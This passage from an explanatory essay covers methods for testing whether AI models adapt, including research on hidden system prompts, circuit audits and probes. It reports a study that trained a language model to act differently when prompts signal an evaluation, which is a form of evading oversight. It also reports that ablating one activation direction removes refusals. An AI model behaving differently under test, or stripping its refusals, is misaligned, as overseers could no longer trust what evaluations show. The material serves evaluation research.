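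If the improvement disappears in a new conversation, it depended on something tied to the old one, probably the context, though with sticky routing it could be the server. The tester can check by pasting the old transcript into a new conversation. If the improvement returns consistently over many trials, the text is enough to produce it. If the improvement survives in a new conversation without the transcript, the tester can try a new account. If it disappears there, it probably came from stored user memory, and if it remains, it came from a change to the whole service.

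### What a hidden prompt can conceal

Starting a new conversation does not remove a hidden system prompt. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked whether a user can work out a model's internal state when it has such a prompt. They treated the model as a dynamical system, which is one whose state changes by a fixed rule. The state is the context, which gains a new token and drops the oldest at each step. The internal activations depend only on the context and the weights.

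The indistinguishable set for a given user prompt and output contains all the sequences of internal activations that could have produced that output. The model is observable for that prompt if the set has at most one member for every output. Without a hidden prompt, the user can read every token in the context, and the context determines the activations, so the model is observable. This result is limited because the user still needs the weights to calculate the activations.

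A model can produce the same text from different hidden prompts, even when its activations differ. The researchers tried 100 hidden prompts, each one token long, on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, which always chose the most likely next token. After 100 tokens of output, the largest group of prompts that produced identical text still included about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompts were averages of several tokens, which don't correspond to any word, the figures were about 70% and 15%.

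They also tested a hidden memory that the model's own activity updates at every step. The user knew what the memory contained at the start but not which of 20 update rules the model was using. The largest group of rules that produced identical text contained about 80% of the rules for GPT-2 and 30% for LLaMA-2-7B. This case is the closest to internal adaptation, because a hidden memory could keep a changing record of the user with no visible effect.

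A well-chosen user prompt can reveal much more. When the researchers optimized one for GPT-2, the largest group of indistinguishable hidden prompts shrank to about 1% of the 1,000 they tried. Real system prompts are much longer than one token and usually affect the output more, so these percentages do not apply to commercial services. But a long prompt can also contain an instruction that has no effect until a particular subject comes up. For example, a tester who never mentions Lisbon will probably miss an instruction to answer in French whenever someone mentions Lisbon.

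### Models that respond to signs of a test

A model could also behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyzes what a tester can infer in that case. A hypothesis here specifies how the model behaves in every possible interaction. Two hypotheses are equivalent under a test if they give the same probability to every set of results the test could produce. The indistinguishability set of a hypothesis contains all the hypotheses equivalent to it under that test.

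The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester sees behavior in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible hypotheses include models that respond to signs of being tested.
3. At least two hypotheses agree on everything the test covers but differ elsewhere.

It concludes that no test of this kind can tell those two hypotheses apart. This conclusion follows mostly from the third assumption, and the same reasoning applies to a machine that changes its behavior after the longest test. The signs of testing add a reason why more testing may not help. If every question in a test contains the same sign, asking a thousand times as many questions makes the tester no better able to tell the two hypotheses apart.

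In one simulation, two agents had to cross a grid containing lava. The first always avoided the lava, while the second took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. In the test, where guardrails were always present, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

Santos-Grueiro then built a language model that behaves this way by further training Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion parameters. From about 1,500 examples, it learned to output a "refuse" label when its system prompt announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when the prompt announced ordinary use. On new questions, with the system prompts used in training, it gave the intended label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts without changing their meaning, it gave the intended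 label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and neither label in two thirds of them.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can easily produce a model of this kind. The researcher trained the behavior deliberately, so the experiment does not show that commercial models are like this. The model also seems to have learned to recognize particular wordings rather than tests in general. A tester who reworded the prompts would have noticed something was wrong without looking inside the model.

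The theorem does not show that behavioral tests are uninformative, and Santos-Grueiro explicitly rejects that reading. A test still rules out every hypothesis that predicts different results, and it can reveal failures directly. Testers can also make their tests look more like ordinary use. The paper proves that the difference in behavior between testing and use, measured by total variation, is at most

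$$\sqrt{2I},$$

where $I$ is the amount of information the model's input gives about which situation it is in. For example, suppose a model has a single cue that correctly indicates a test or ordinary use 55% of the time. Then $I$ is about 0.005, and the probability of any response can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The difficulty is in knowing $I$, because a model may pick up cues that the tester has overlooked.

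### What the tester can report

With these controls, a tester might report the following:

Over three days, with memory and search turned off, the service solved 70% of new puzzles after ten related examples and 50% after ten unrelated ones. Each figure comes from 200 separate conversations, interleaved across accounts. The gain disappeared in new conversations and returned when we pasted in the old transcript. Our fixed set of tests detected no change in the service.

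The tester can then conclude that the service adapts to examples within a conversation under these conditions, but not how it does so. The model may be learning a rule from the examples or recognizing a type of puzzle it could already solve. Hidden software might also be detecting the pattern and adding advice to the prompt, in which case the service adapts even if the model does not.

If the tester had found no gain, they could have reported only that the service did not adapt in these tests. It might still adapt to other puzzles, after more examples, or when nothing in the conversation suggests a test.

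## When internal access is needed, and what it costs

Access to a chatbot's internals could show how it adapts within a conversation, but that evidence also comes from a finite number of trials. He and colleagues worked out when such trials can establish a claim about a mechanism, and how many the tester needs.

### The price of a claim

Suppose the claim is that a network has some internal property. Its rivals are all the mechanisms under consideration that lack the property. In each trial the tester takes an action, such as setting an input and recording a unit, and each mechanism gives every possible outcome a probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, is the average amount by which one trial raises the logarithm of the odds in favor of the true mechanism over a given rival. The information distance from the true mechanism $\theta$ to the nearest rival $\theta'$ is

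$$D^* = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big),$$

where $w_a$ is the fraction of trials spent on action $a$, and $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of its outcomes. The tester picks the mix of actions that works best against the rival that is hardest to exclude. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. At 0.01 nats per trial, the odds typically grow by about 1% with each trial.

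Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim when it is false. He and colleagues proved that any test certain to confirm the true claim eventually needs an average of at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, this is $3.0/0.01$, or about 300 trials. A related bound implies that a tester who stops after 100 has at most about a 56% chance of confirming the claim.

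If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. The chance of confirming a true claim then never exceeds $\alpha$, so the tester could do as well by asserting the claim at random 5% of the time.

The formula agrees with the earlier comparison of the systems (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). An alternating input gave 0.5 nats per step, so the minimum is six steps, which is the number of steps the odds took to reach 20 to 1.

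The value of $D^*$ for the claim that a drone's controller learns depends on the list of rivals. A big enough lookup table matches a learner exactly in any black-box test of limited length, so $D^*$ is zero if the list includes such tables. Removing rivals can only raise $D^*$. A tester who argues that 2,084 parameters cannot hold the table is removing it from the list, and the resulting $D^*$ is only as reliable as that argument.

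### Two networks that match at one delay

He and colleagues built two networks for which $D^*$ is exactly zero in one kind of behavioral test. Each network has four units that are either on or off. In the recurrent network, each unit turns on if an odd number of the other three were on, and it follows this rule correctly between 78% and 85% of the time. The other network is a feed-forward chain in which each unit correctly copies the one before it about 70% of the time.

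The input is the starting value of unit 1. Two updates later, the tester reads unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain. In the recurrent network, the starting value of unit 1 reaches the output by three routes and every other starting value by two. Two contributions of the same value cancel in an odd-or-even count, so only the input remains, along with noise. The output equals the input with probability 0.578. In the chain, the output equals the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has the same probability:

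$$0.697^2 + 0.303^2 = 0.578.$$

A million trials at this delay would give no evidence about which network the tester has. Recording one interior unit after the first update gives average odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

The two networks match only at a delay of two updates. After one update, unit 1 of the recurrent network depends on the other three units but not on its own starting value, while unit 2 of the chain is a noisy copy of the input. Across starting values, their output probabilities differ by up to 0.477 after one update and 0.074 after three. A black-box tester could tell them apart by varying the delay, though a larger feed-forward network could match the recurrent one at more delays.

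### Audits of language models

He and colleagues applied the same method to circuits in language models. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They also ran the model on a second prompt that repeated Mary instead, so the right answer was John. They then copied the outputs of selected attention heads (units that work in parallel within each attention layer) from the second run into the first. If the model now preferred John, those heads carried the answer. The circuit size is the smallest number of heads that switches the answer this way on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

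Models with similar accuracy had circuits of different sizes. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models of the same design needed two, and all six were at least 98.9% accurate. In ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in random seed, final accuracy was between 91% and 99%. The circuit needed one head in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set the researchers found had five heads.

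Circuits also changed during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onward, but the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to the circuit. However, models can be equally accurate without behaving identically, and a tester who compared their exact probabilities might have found differences.

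The number of trials needed to confirm a circuit claim depends on how far the success rate of the best set of heads is from the threshold. If that set succeeds 92% of the time, confirming that its rate is above 90% takes at least about 1,260 trials. At 91%, it takes at least about 5,230, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

Researchers often estimate success rates from a batch of prompts and report the circuit that clears the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Chance alone can explain most of this. A set of heads with a true success rate of 89.5% will succeed on more than 90 of 100 random prompts about 39% of the time. He and colleagues designed certificates that keep sampling until the evidence is strong enough. The certificates accepted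 none of these false claims in 3,600 audits of these language models.

The researchers then audited seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the first live trial, they recorded each claim and the number of trials they expected it to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 live trials per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of trials fell within the range they had predicted with 80% confidence. The high success rate partly reflects how they chose the claims, because a pilot study had already suggested that each was true and that most could be tested with a manageable number of trials. Finding candidate circuits and running the pilots took about 8 million interventions on stored activations, compared with 340,000 live trials for the certificates.

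Showing that no smaller circuit is sufficient takes far more trials than finding one that is. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, He and colleagues needed 100 live trials to certify that some set of three heads was enough to recall capital cities. To certify that no pair was enough, they had to check all 56,280 pairs, which took 114,148 trials. An exhaustive check of sets of three would have to cover more than six million. A tester who wants to show that a network contains no learning procedure faces a similar problem, but the list of candidates to check is much less definite.

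The same paper tested refusal, a safety mechanism. It took 120 to 200 live trials to certify that removing a single direction from the activations would end most refusals in the five models that refused most harmful requests. These models refused 65–91% of a set of 572 harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% afterward. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

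These audits concern circuit size and refusal, not learning or search. To estimate the resources needed to check a claim about learning in the same way, a tester would first need an intervention whose success or failure shows whether the network learns.

### Limits of white-box access

Internal access to a network may not reveal everything relevant in it. In one of He and colleagues' examples, two of a network's five units are not recorded. If one unrecorded unit becomes more reliable and the other less reliable, the recorded units can behave exactly as before, no matter how long they are recorded. Setting one of the unrecorded units by hand once reveals the difference. A tester who runs the network can usually record every activation, but one who relies on a provider may get activations from only a few layers.

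Even complete access to a network's internals leaves room for different explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on its own, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates per subnetwork.

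They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for matching parts of the network. To test a match, they changed a variable in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even this intervention test did not single out one explanation.

The estimator and the pair of filters from the section on input-output records show how this can happen. The filters store $r$ and $s$, but $s/2$ always equals the estimator's smoothed reading $p$, and $(r-s)/3$ always equals its estimate $q$. If a tester raises $r$, $q$ rises and $p$ is unchanged. At the next step, $q$ moves a fifth of the way toward $p$, exactly as it would in the estimator. The estimator's algorithm passes every such test on the filters if the tester accepts combinations of stored numbers as variables, but fails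 if each variable has to be a single stored number.

Such ambiguity may persist in realistic networks. Méloux and colleagues found that widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped at about four.

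Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation must be unique, since one that lets us predict and control behavior may be good enough. A tester only needs the explanations to agree on the property in question. If every explanation that passes the tests includes a stored estimate that the network updates from data, the tester does not have to choose among them.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an algorithm rather than which algorithm each one runs. They point out that aligning a candidate algorithm with a network doesn't guarantee that the network runs it. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behavior on the task, then compare the networks' internal representations. If representations differ no more between the two networks than between variants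 of the same one, the networks probably share an algorithm.

One test of the method used 600 transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers were all at least 96% accurate and used six hand-built algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. The method distinguished all six. On a similarity scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On the task with two names, similarity scores were much higher within the GPT-2 and Pythia families than between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

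A tester could use this method to compare an unknown controller with a network built to run a known learning algorithm. A close match would be useful evidence of learning, but a poor match would rule out only that algorithm.

### Information that a model does not use

Linear probes show what information the activations contain, but the network may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies this in a vision transformer trained to count objects. The model represents each patch of an image with a token and has an extra summary token that supplies the final answer. The researchers trained probes to read the count from different tokens, then copied tokens between images with different counts to see whether the answer changed.

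Probing and copying tokens often gave different results. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from tokens that covered an object. Yet copying such a token from a two-object image to the same object in a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from these tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but copying them had no effect. The summary token contained the count by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers. The researchers suggest that the network was still writing to the summary token in the middle layers, which would overwrite the copied value.

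A probe may also mix information a model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that predicts whether the language model Gemma-2-9B treats a statement as true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 200 features the probe weighted most, only 22 were also among the 200 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

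Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, although it altered the probe's reading much more. Removing random features changed about 1%. When the researchers chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was narrower. Removing features on both lists changed 12% of answers, and removing those that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%. The results support testing a probe by intervention, but the features that ranked high only for the probe also had some effect on the model.

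### What interventions add

An intervention can show that an internal value affects behavior. With white-box access to the drone's controller, a tester could check for a learning procedure in four steps:

1. Use a probe to locate the estimate of the load during flights with different loads.
2. Change that estimate to match a heavier load without changing the sensor readings. If the thrust rises by the right amount, the controller uses the estimate.
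3. Let the flight continue. A learning procedure should correct the altered estimate as new errors arrive.
4. Hold the estimate fixed and repeat the ten attempts. If the drone no longer improves, updates to this estimate caused the improvement.

An integral term would pass all four steps. It stores a correction, uses it, adjusts it in response to errors, and stops improving if the tester holds the correction fixed. White-box access reveals the whole update rule, but the tester still needs a definition of learning to decide whether such a simple rule counts.

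Some of the best evidence about learning and search comes from interventions. When researchers rewrote a Sokoban agent's plan, the agent took the new route. In another experiment, inserting one Markov chain's summary into a transformer made its predictions follow that chain. In both cases, the researchers predicted a specific change and observed it. This is more convincing than a drop in performance after damage, because damaging almost any important part of a network makes it perform worse.

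Interventions can also produce false negatives and false positives. Other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a disabled part, so a lack of effect does not prove that the part was unused. An intervention may push the network into a state it never normally enters and activate connections that ordinarily do nothing. Tiwari and colleagues therefore checked that the model still answered only "True" or "False" after each intervention, and compared the effects with those of removing random features.

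Studying a model's internals is expensive. It takes computing power and researchers' time, and it also slows experiments, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token. Behavior that develops over many tokens remains hard to explain, and this includes internal adaptation, which appears only over a series of attempts or examples.

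Barez and colleagues recommend combining internal analysis with behavioral tests, which take fewer resources. They consider internal analysis necessary for verifying that a model lacks a capability, because behavioral tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also consider it necessary for guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. A tester can therefore start with black-box tests of whether the drone adapts, and examine the network's internals only if the mechanism matters.

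### The least access for each claim

The table applies to a tester who does not know the network's exact design. A tester who knew enough about the design could in principle support all five claims with black-box access, because in some classes of network the outputs determine the weights.

| Claim | Least access that could establish it | What the tester must assume or control |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on past inputs | Black-box | The present input is identical in the runs compared, and there are enough runs to exclude chance |
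| Behavior improves with experience | Black-box; state access to show that the improvement depends on the hidden state | Comparison runs without relevant experience are equally difficult, and the weights and any outside software stay the same |
| The model stores an estimate of its environment | Black-box to show that memory contains the information; white-box with interventions to show that the model stores and uses an estimate | A rule says which combinations of internal values count as a variable |
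| The model runs a learning procedure | White-box with interventions | The same rule for variables applies, and a definition of learning settles borderline cases such as an integral term |
| The model runs a search | White-box with interventions | The tester can recognize candidates inside the network, and a definition says what counts as comparing them |
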